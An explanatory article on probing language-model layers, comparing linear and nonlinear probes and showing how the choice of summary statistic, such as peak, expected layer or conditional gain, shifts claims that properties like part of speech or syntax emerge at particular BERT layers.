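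They also used the results to respond to *Pareto Probing*. They argue that part-of-speech labelling is hard enough to be informative when the learner has few examples, and that the flat frontiers therefore reflect a crude measure of complexity.

Pimentel and Cotterell approximated the learner with a single trained probe at each dataset size, so the number they measured is close to what an ordinary probing experiment gives. The main difference is that they interpret the training gap as part of the result instead of an error. Researchers can then legitimately claim that layer 10 provides more information than layer 5 to a learner with 1,000 examples. They have to state the number of examples because the best layer can change with it, as it did for ELMo when Whitney and colleagues increased the data.

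Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure to codelength partly because it settles at a finite value as data grows, whereas codelength keeps increasing.

### Building the probe like part of the model

Pimentel and colleagues proposed the architectural bottleneck principle in 2022 for researchers who want to know how much information a model component could extract from its input. Under this principle, the probe should have the same structure as the component. A linear output layer therefore calls for a linear probe, which gives Alain and Bengio's choice a justification at the last layer.

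Pimentel and colleagues' attentional probe, which copies an attention head, gives each pair of words a score,

α_ij = (K r_i)ᵀ (Q r_j)

where r_i and r_j are the words' vectors and K and Q are matrices that the probe learns. As in a real attention head, a softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add up to one. The probability of a syntax tree is the product of the weights on its edges, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees.

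They estimated that the syntax tree of an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information. The best layers gave these results:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The total is an estimate from a larger neural parser, so the true shares could be lower. An untrained model with BERT's architecture did not give similar results, which suggests that training made the trees accessible. A more restricted probe, which forced K and Q to be equal, extracted at most 23 bits. This restriction makes the score between two words the same in both directions, as in some earlier syntax probes, so those probes may have underestimated what an attention head could use.

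The peak at layer 7 is evidence of where a single attention head could best recover a syntax tree, but not of where BERT uses one. When Pimentel and colleagues took the weights from BERT's own attention heads, none strongly resembled syntax trees, although several heads might represent a tree together. The score is an upper limit on what one such head extracts, and several heads or later layers together might extract more. The principle also doesn't determine which component the probe should resemble. A curve from a probe built like a feed-forward block could peak at a different layer, so any claim about stages would need to specify the component.

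### How current models read their own activations

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) extend the case for linear probes to the inside of transformers in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They point out that transformers pass information through linear maps, both at the output and when attention copies information between positions. They prove that if such a map reads a feature correctly in every context, the relevant part of the activations must always lie in the same linear subspace.

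One experiment tested the role of the output layer with a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97, replacing its linear output with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the model represented the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output therefore permits a representation that a linear probe can read, but does not guarantee one.

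The theorem assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, so it doesn't show that all features are linear. A feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function after its first matrix, so it can respond to the XOR of two features even if no direction in its input represents the XOR. Under the architectural bottleneck principle, an MLP would be the right probe for such a block.

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes did badly at predicting whether each square was empty, black or white, while MLP probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, and linear probes succeeded. The original labels resemble the XOR example,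 because a piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and which colour the current player is playing.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable stored in a nonlinear form, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. This is only modest support for linear probes, because most studies of this kind search only with linear maps (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025).

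Whether a layer encodes information linearly or nonlinearly may matter for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a probe gap for each layer as the accuracy of an MLP minus that of a linear readout. It predicts that steering is unlikely to work where the gap is large. However, the linear readout is the model's own output layer, not a trained probe, so some of the gap could come from linearly encoded information along directions the output layer doesn't use.

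The choice between simple and powerful methods also arises when researchers test what a model uses. Sutter and colleagues studied interventions that replace part of a model's activations with those from another input, then check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. A learned map determines which part to replace. In a small three-layer network, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly at every layer. The results with nonlinear maps therefore gave no reason to place the algorithm's variable in a particular layer, much as a more powerful probe can remove an apparent stage from a probing curve.

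Nonlinear maps even worked perfectly on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The task was to finish sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The complexity of the map needed therefore fell as the model learned. A researcher could apply the same idea to depth by plotting the simplest probe that reaches a fixed score at each layer.

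## How the probe and the summary statistic move a claimed boundary

To claim that a property appears at layer 10, a researcher has to reduce a probing curve to one number. Researchers usually choose the layer with the highest score, but they could also choose the first layer that comes close to that score, the layer with the largest gain, or an average of the layer numbers weighted by gain. These rules often give different layers for the same curve, and changing the probe can change all of their results.

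### Two invented curves

Suppose a model has an embedding layer, numbered 0, and six layers above it. A researcher trains a linear probe and an MLP on each layer and gets these accuracies, in percent:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 60 | 66 | 76 | 87 | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| MLP | 80 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 91 |

Four rules then place the boundary at these layers:

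| Rule | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 5 | 4 |
| First layer within 3 points of the peak | 4 | 2 |
| Layer with the largest gain over the one before | 3 | 1 |
| Mean layer, weighted by gain | 2.33 | 1.15 |

The last rule multiplies each layer's number by its gain over the layer before, adds up the results and divides by the total gain. The linear probe's gains are 6, 10, 11, 3, 1 and −1, so its weighted mean is

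(1×6 + 2×10 + 3×11 + 4×3 + 5×1 − 6×1) / 30 ≈ 2.33

A researcher could therefore place the same property anywhere from layer 1 to layer 5. Replacing the linear probe with the MLP moves the boundary one or two layers earlier, and changing the rule moves it by up to three layers.

The second rule's result can depend on the chosen margin. Raising it from 3 points to 5 moves the linear probe's boundary from layer 4 to layer 3, while the MLP's stays at layer 2. The MLP's accuracies at layers 3, 4 and 5 are within 0.2 points of each other, so another training run could easily put its peak at any of the three.

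The weighted mean depends heavily on the last layer. Adding up how far each earlier layer falls short of the last one, then dividing by the total gain, gives the same number:

(30 + 24 + 14 + 3 + 0 − 1) / 30 ≈ 2.33

The last layer's accuracy affects every term in the weighted mean. If the MLP's accuracy stayed at 92.1% at layer 6 instead of dropping to 91%, its weighted mean would rise from 1.15 to 1.60, even with the same accuracy at layers 0 to 5.

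Subtracting control accuracy can move the boundary again. If the linear probe's control accuracy falls by 2 points per layer, from 70% at layer 0 to 58% at layer 6, selectivity is −10, −2, 10, 23, 28, 31 and 32, and it peaks at layer 6. The same effect reversed the order of ELMo's two layers for part of speech.

### The pipeline claim about BERT

Tenney and colleagues made the best-known claim about stages in 2019, when they argued that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline. In such a pipeline, separate programs run in sequence. The early ones tag parts of speech and work out the grammar, and the later ones identify who did what to whom and which phrases refer to the same thing.

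In their method, edge probing, a probe labels marked stretches of a sentence. In "The committee approved the budget", a probe for semantic roles receives "approved" and "the budget" and should label "the budget" as the thing acted on. The probe combines the vectors in each stretch using learned weights and passes the result to an MLP.

Tenney and colleagues gave each probe several layers at once and located each task in two ways. For the first, the probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers,

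h = γ · (s_0·h_0 + s_1·h_1 + … + s_L·h_L)

where h_ℓ is a token's vector at layer ℓ and γ sets the overall scale. The mixing weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns one set of them for each task during training, and their average position is the centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

The second method is cumulative scoring. One probe receives only layer 0, the next receives layers 0 and 1, and so on up to a probe that receives every layer. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

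Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

and the expected layer is

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

This is the weighted mean from the invented example, applied to cumulative scores instead of single-layer ones. For the 24-layer BERT, the two statistics give these layers, with the tasks in pipeline order:

| Task | Centre of gravity | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Type of phrase | 13.1 | 3.8 |
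| Type of grammatical dependency | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| Type of named entity | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| Semantic role | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| Properties of a participant, such as acting on purpose | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Relation between two things | 12.8 | 9.4 |

The expected layers rise almost steadily down the table. The centres of gravity rise for most of the way, but the last two tasks, which depend heavily on meaning, fall back to just after part of speech. The two statistics also place tasks at different layers. Part of speech has an expected layer of 3.4 but a centre of gravity of 11.7.

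Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. Tenney and colleagues found the largest gains mostly in layers 1 to 7 and the largest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that a probe can guess many examples from shallow clues in the early layers, while harder examples need later ones. A probe that can use every layer won't necessarily give the most weight to the layer where a property first became readable if the property is easier to read from a later one.

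A centre of gravity near 12 is also hard to interpret. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 would give exactly 12, and so would a single large weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues report that the weights for the last two tasks in the table are close to uniform, so their centres of gravity do not point to a particular layer.

The length of the vectors can also distort the mixing weights. Suppose a probe relies equally on layers 10 and 20, but the vectors at layer 20 are twice as long. The probe would then give layer 10 a weight of 2/3 and layer 20 a weight of 1/3. The centre of gravity would be 13.3 instead of 15, only because the vectors differ in length. Rescaling every layer's vectors to the same average length before mixing avoids this.

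### How well the tasks follow the pipeline

Tenney and colleagues judged the order mainly by looking at these numbers and at graphs of the weights and gains. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested it statistically by numbering the eight tasks in pipeline order and correlating each statistic with those numbers. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer (p = 0.0005) but 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which is weak enough to be chance with eight tasks (p = 0.44).

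Rank correlations, which use only the order of the tasks, are about 0.10 for one statistic and 0.90 for the other, so a few extreme values do not explain the contrast. Whether BERT follows the pipeline therefore depends almost entirely on which statistic a reader trusts.

Niu and colleagues also object to the expected layer, calling it a statistical fallacy to weight gains by layer number. They argue that layer numbers are ordinal, meaning that they give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may change the representation far more than the step from layer 20 to layer 21, so an average of layer numbers has no clear meaning.

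That may be too strong. Every layer in BERT has the same structure, so an average layer number does describe a position in the stack. The more serious difficulty is that the average can fall where very little happens. If a task gained equally from all 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5. If 80% of the gain came from layer 1 and the remaining 20% were spread evenly over all 24 layers, it would be

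0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 3.3

If only 30% of the gain came at layer 1 and the other 70% were spread evenly, the expected layer would be about 9.1. The expected layers of these two invented tasks are nearly as far apart as those of part of speech and relations in BERT, yet both tasks gain most at layer 1.

The real gains look somewhat like this. Niu and colleagues point out that all eight tasks have their largest gain in the first four layers, and six have it in the first layer. They also measured how far each task's gains are from being evenly spread. This measure correlates with pipeline order at −0.869, so tasks late in the pipeline tend to have more evenly spread gains, as do harder tasks. A high expected layer could therefore mean that a task is hard and improves a little at every layer, not that BERT performs it late.

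Some of the pipeline order still appears without averaging layer numbers. For each task, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by gain and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely that ranking follows depth. This statistic compares the order of every pair of items in two rankings, and is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. Here a high value means that the gains shrink steadily from the first layer to the last. The value is 0.659 for part of speech and 0.261 for relations. Across the eight tasks, τ correlates with pipeline order at −0.793 (p = 0.02), so later tasks tend to gain relatively more from later layers.

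This supports a gradual difference between tasks, at least for the probe Tenney and colleagues used, but not separate stages at particular layers. Niu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline claim is "at best, inconclusive". In their view, the evidence fits equally well with BERT holding surface, grammatical and semantic information together throughout its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

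Negative gains cause another problem for the expected layer. A probe with more layers has access to everything the previous probe had, so an ideal probe would never do worse. In practice, scores often drop. Tenney and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting, since a new layer may add distracting features. A negative gain gives its layer a negative weight, so the result is no longer an average in the usual sense. If a task gains 1 point at layer 2 and nothing afterwards, its expected layer is 2. An extra 0.2 points at layer 24 would move it to 5.7, while a loss of 0.2 points there would move it to −3.5, a layer that doesn't exist. The problem is worst for tasks with a small total gain.

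### Peaks, sentences and random seeds

Niu and colleagues also re-examined a claim based on peaks. In 2019, Jawahar and colleagues trained ordinary single-layer probes on the 12-layer BERT for ten tasks. They concluded that surface information, such as sentence length, is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The peaks for the three kinds of task are

- surface: layers 3 and 4
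- syntax: layers 6, 7 and 9
- meaning: layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12

Across all ten tasks, the peaks agree moderately with the claimed order (τ = 0.596). Without the two surface tasks, τ falls to 0.269. Niu and colleagues then tried a different rule, which assigns each task its own layer to maximize the product of the accuracies. Under this rule, τ is 0.455 for all the tasks and 0.049 for the syntax and meaning tasks alone. The surface tasks come first under both rules, but the boundary between syntax and meaning nearly disappears.

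The curves are too flat for peaks to be reliable. On one of the tasks, predicting the tense of the main verb, accuracy varies by at most 0.3 points from layer 6 to layer 11. A claim that tense belongs to the top of the network rather than the middle would depend on a difference of 0.3 points or less.

For their own experiment, Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc. For each sentence, it learns how much weight to give each word within a layer, and then each layer. Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights are the same for every sentence, so they cannot show whether the useful layers vary from one sentence to another. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc with 20 random seeds on the same ten tasks and kept the results from 30 passes through the training data.

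For one seed, the layer weights have a τ of 0.503 with the claimed order, which falls to 0.134 without the surface tasks. The single-layer peaks show a similar pattern, although they come from a different probe and a different statistic. This agreement is better evidence than either method gives alone, but it supports only the early position of surface information.

The useful layer also depends on the sentence and the random seed. In the bigram shift task, the probe has to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Niu and colleagues identified the layer with the largest weight for each test sentence. With seed 0, this layer had a standard deviation of 2.16 layers across sentences, and for many sentences it was layer 12. With seed 1, the standard deviation was 0.78, and the cluster at layer 12 was gone. BERT's weights were frozen, so the seed changed only the probe's random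 starting point.

Niu and colleagues argue that attention weights are less affected by overfitting than accuracy is, because training does not optimise for them. This is not very convincing, since training adjusts the attention weights and the classifier together to reduce the same loss. The difference between the two seeds also shows how unstable the weights can be.

### What a layer adds to the embeddings

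A layer can score well because it preserves information that was already in the embeddings. Conditional probing, the control in which Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's embeddings as well as a layer's vector, measures what the layer adds to them. With E for the embedding and R for the layer's vector, the score in terms of usable information is

conditional score = H_V(Y|E) − H_V(Y|E, R)

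The more common baseline subtracts the embedding's score from the layer's:

baselined score = H_V(Y|E) − H_V(Y|R)

Since H_V(Y|E) is the same at every layer, the baselined curve has the same shape as the ordinary usable-information curve and the same peak. The conditional curve can have a different shape. It differs from the baselined curve by

H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|E, R)

which is how much the embedding helps a probe that already has the layer. If a layer has kept everything useful in the embedding in an accessible form, this is close to zero. If the layer has made the word harder to identify, the embedding helps more, and the conditional score gives the layer back what it would otherwise lose.

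Suppose a probe tags 85% of words correctly from the embeddings. From layer 4 it gets 95%, or 95.5% with the embeddings added. From layer 8 it gets 94%, or 96% with the embeddings added. Layer 4 gives higher accuracy on its own, but layer 8 adds more to the embeddings, 11 points compared with 10.5.

Word identity usually becomes harder to read with depth, as Li and Subramani's curves show, so the embeddings should help more at later layers. If that help never shrinks with depth, the conditional peak cannot come before the ordinary one. A peak that moves deeper under conditional probing doesn't necessarily mean that the ordinary peak was wrong, because the ordinary score measures everything a probe can use at a layer, while the conditional score measures only what the layer adds to the embeddings.

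The method also increases the probe's capacity. Adding the embedding doubles the number of inputs when the two vectors have the same length, so the probe with both vectors has more weights and can overfit more easily than the probe it is compared with. The number of extra inputs is the same at every layer, so this is a bigger problem for the curve's height than for its shape.

### What a layer adds to the layer before it

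Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, changed the baseline from the embeddings to the previous layer. In a pipeline, they argue, a part-of-speech tagger belongs where it adds the tags, however long later programs keep passing them on. They therefore looked for the layer with the largest gain. With Acc(ℓ) for the accuracy at layer ℓ, and Acc(ℓ, k) for the accuracy of a probe that receives layers ℓ and k together, they compared four statistics:

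| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Global baselined | Acc(ℓ) − Acc(0) | Accuracy above the embeddings |
| Global conditional | Acc(ℓ, 0) − Acc(0) | What the layer adds to the embeddings |
| Local baselined | Acc(ℓ) − Acc(ℓ − 1) | The slope of the accuracy curve |
| Local conditional | Acc(ℓ, ℓ − 1) − Acc(ℓ − 1) | What the layer adds to the one before |

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, with two pairs of tasks. In the first pair, the probe tags parts of speech and is scored either on words that carry their most frequent tag or on words that carry a less frequent one. If "run" is most often a verb, then "run" as a noun belongs to the second group. In the second pair, the probe finds either a word's parent in the syntax tree or its grandparent. They expected the second task in each pair to come later in the network.

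The table shows the layer with the highest value of each statistic, averaged over the seven models:

| Statistic | Most frequent tag | Less frequent tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global baselined (same peak as accuracy) | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Global conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Local baselined | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Local conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

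For the most frequent tags, the boundary is at layer 3.6 by accuracy, 7.3 by conditional probing and 2.3 by local gain. The probe doesn't cause these differences, since all the figures come from an MLP with 64 hidden units, trained in the same way on text from 1,000 sentences, with accuracies averaged over ten random seeds.

The order of the tags also depends on the statistic. By accuracy, the less frequent tags peak later than the most frequent ones, as is usually expected. By conditional probing, the two groups peak at almost the same layer on average, and the less frequent tags peak earlier in four of the seven models. By local gain, the less frequent tags come first in five models and tie in the other two. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the less frequent tags do not emerge later in the network.

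The reversal occurs because the tags start from different accuracies at the embeddings. A less frequent tag is almost impossible to predict from the word alone, so the first layer that adds context helps a great deal. Accuracy on these tags can then keep rising slightly for several layers, so it peaks later even though the largest gain came first. The most frequent tags already have high accuracy at the embeddings, so their gains are small and can fall at almost any layer.

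Averages over the seven models also hide large differences. These are the layers for the most frequent tags in three of them:

| Model | Accuracy | Global conditional | Local baselined |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Swedish | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Turkish | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The choice of statistic moves the boundary by nine of the twelve layers in the Swedish model but by only one in the Turkish model. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that the models differ in training data as well as language, so their experiment can't show which caused the difference.

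The largest gain reflects only one layer, so Kunz and Kuhlmann also calculated each layer's share of the total. They took the local conditional gains, set any negative ones to zero, and divided each gain by their sum. On average, the first three layers account for about 76% of the gains for both kinds of tag, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents. By this measure, grandparents depend slightly more on later layers, although their largest single gain comes no later. The order did not hold in every model. In the Hebrew model, the first three layers account for 27% of the gains for parents and 51% for grandparents.

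A large gain at layer 1 is weak evidence that the model has learned to do something there. Layer 1 is the first to combine information from several words, and a network with random weights also does this, as Voita and Titov showed with an untrained version of ELMo. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the features most important for their tasks may be surprisingly shallow. Probing an untrained copy of each BERT model would show how much of the gain at layer 1 comes from access to context alone.

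Local gains could also mislead if information became harder to read at one layer and easier at the next, because the second layer would appear to add something that an earlier layer had already made available. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge this possibility, since a transformer's residual stream can carry information past a layer that does not use it.

### The pipeline in newer models

Li and Subramani returned to the pipeline claim in the October 2025 version of their study, titled *Echoes of BERT*. That version added an experiment on eight linguistic tasks and reported that newer models still follow the pipeline's order. The version they published in July 2026 has a different title, and its abstract covers only word identity and inflection, without repeating or withdrawing the claim about order.

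A researcher who wants to order eight tasks must reduce each task's curve to one number, and the two properties in the published abstract show that this number can be badly misleading. A linear probe reads inflection easily at every depth, so the layer where its accuracy peaks is weak evidence of where a model computes inflection. Word identity is hardest to place with the expected-layer formula. Applied to the linear probe's accuracy at five depths of BERT Base, the formula gives a layer of about 7, although accuracy is highest at the embeddings and falls from there. Every gain from one depth to the next is negative, so the formula averages the depths where accuracy was lost.

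The strength of the eight-task finding therefore depends on both the probe and the statistic. If the order appears only in expected layers, it may simply reflect gains that are spread more evenly across layers for harder tasks, as Niu and colleagues suggested for BERT. If it appears in the peaks of linear curves, an MLP could flatten those curves and rearrange the peaks. If the order held with both linear and MLP probes, and by a statistic that does not average layer numbers, a pipeline would be much more credible in newer models than it is in BERT.

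Tikhomirova and Wulff give some reason to expect that the order in which features peak across layers can be more stable than the location of any one feature. They compared three ways of extracting a word's vector from a model, including giving the model the word alone and giving it the word in a sentence, and found that a feature's apparent location depended strongly on the method. But across methods and across their ten models, properties of the word itself tended to peak earlier than features related to experience and emotion. Every probe in the study was linear, so this order might not hold with a more powerful one.

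### Reporting a boundary

The claim that "layer 4 is the first layer within 3 points of the linear probe's peak" is much easier to check than the claim that "the property appears at layer 4", which leaves out both the probe and the rule. Researchers should choose the rule before they look at the curves, since otherwise they can pick the one that gives the clearest story. They should also apply a second rule and report both results. In the invented example, they would report that the linear probe's accuracy rises fastest at layer 3 and is close to its peak by layer 4.

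A claimed boundary should also be tested with probes of different capacity, such as a linear probe and MLPs with 16, 64 and 256 hidden units, each tuned separately. If the boundary stays within a layer or two as capacity grows, the choice of probe matters little over that range. If it moves steadily towards the input, the claim should name the probe, as in "linearly readable from layer 4".

A layer-by-layer probing curve should show the real scores at every layer alongside the control scores and the same probes' scores on an untrained copy of the model.

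Random seeds matter most when the curve is nearly flat. Suppose two layers have true accuracies of 97.0% and 97.3%, and training noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With one run per layer, the worse layer scores higher about 14% of the time. With scores averaged over ten runs per layer, this almost never happens. Choosing a peak from many layers makes the problem worse. If all 32 layers of a model had the same true accuracy, the highest-scoring layer in a single run would still score about 0.4 points above its true accuracy, and it could be any layer.

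The average curve over several seeds gives only one boundary and hides how much the boundary varies between seeds. Applying the rule to each seed's curve and reporting the range of boundaries is more informative. That range doesn't capture the uncertainty from a limited test set. With 10,000 test words, an accuracy of 97% has a standard error of about 0.17 points even if training is perfectly repeatable. Resampling the test sentences many times and finding the boundary each time gives a range that includes this uncertainty.

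Researchers who claim that one task comes before another need to report how often that order holds across seeds and models, because the average layers for two tasks can differ even if the order reverses in half the models. They should also publish the score for every layer. Tenney and colleagues showed their gains only as unlabelled bar charts, so Niu and colleagues had to work from the order of the bars instead of their values.
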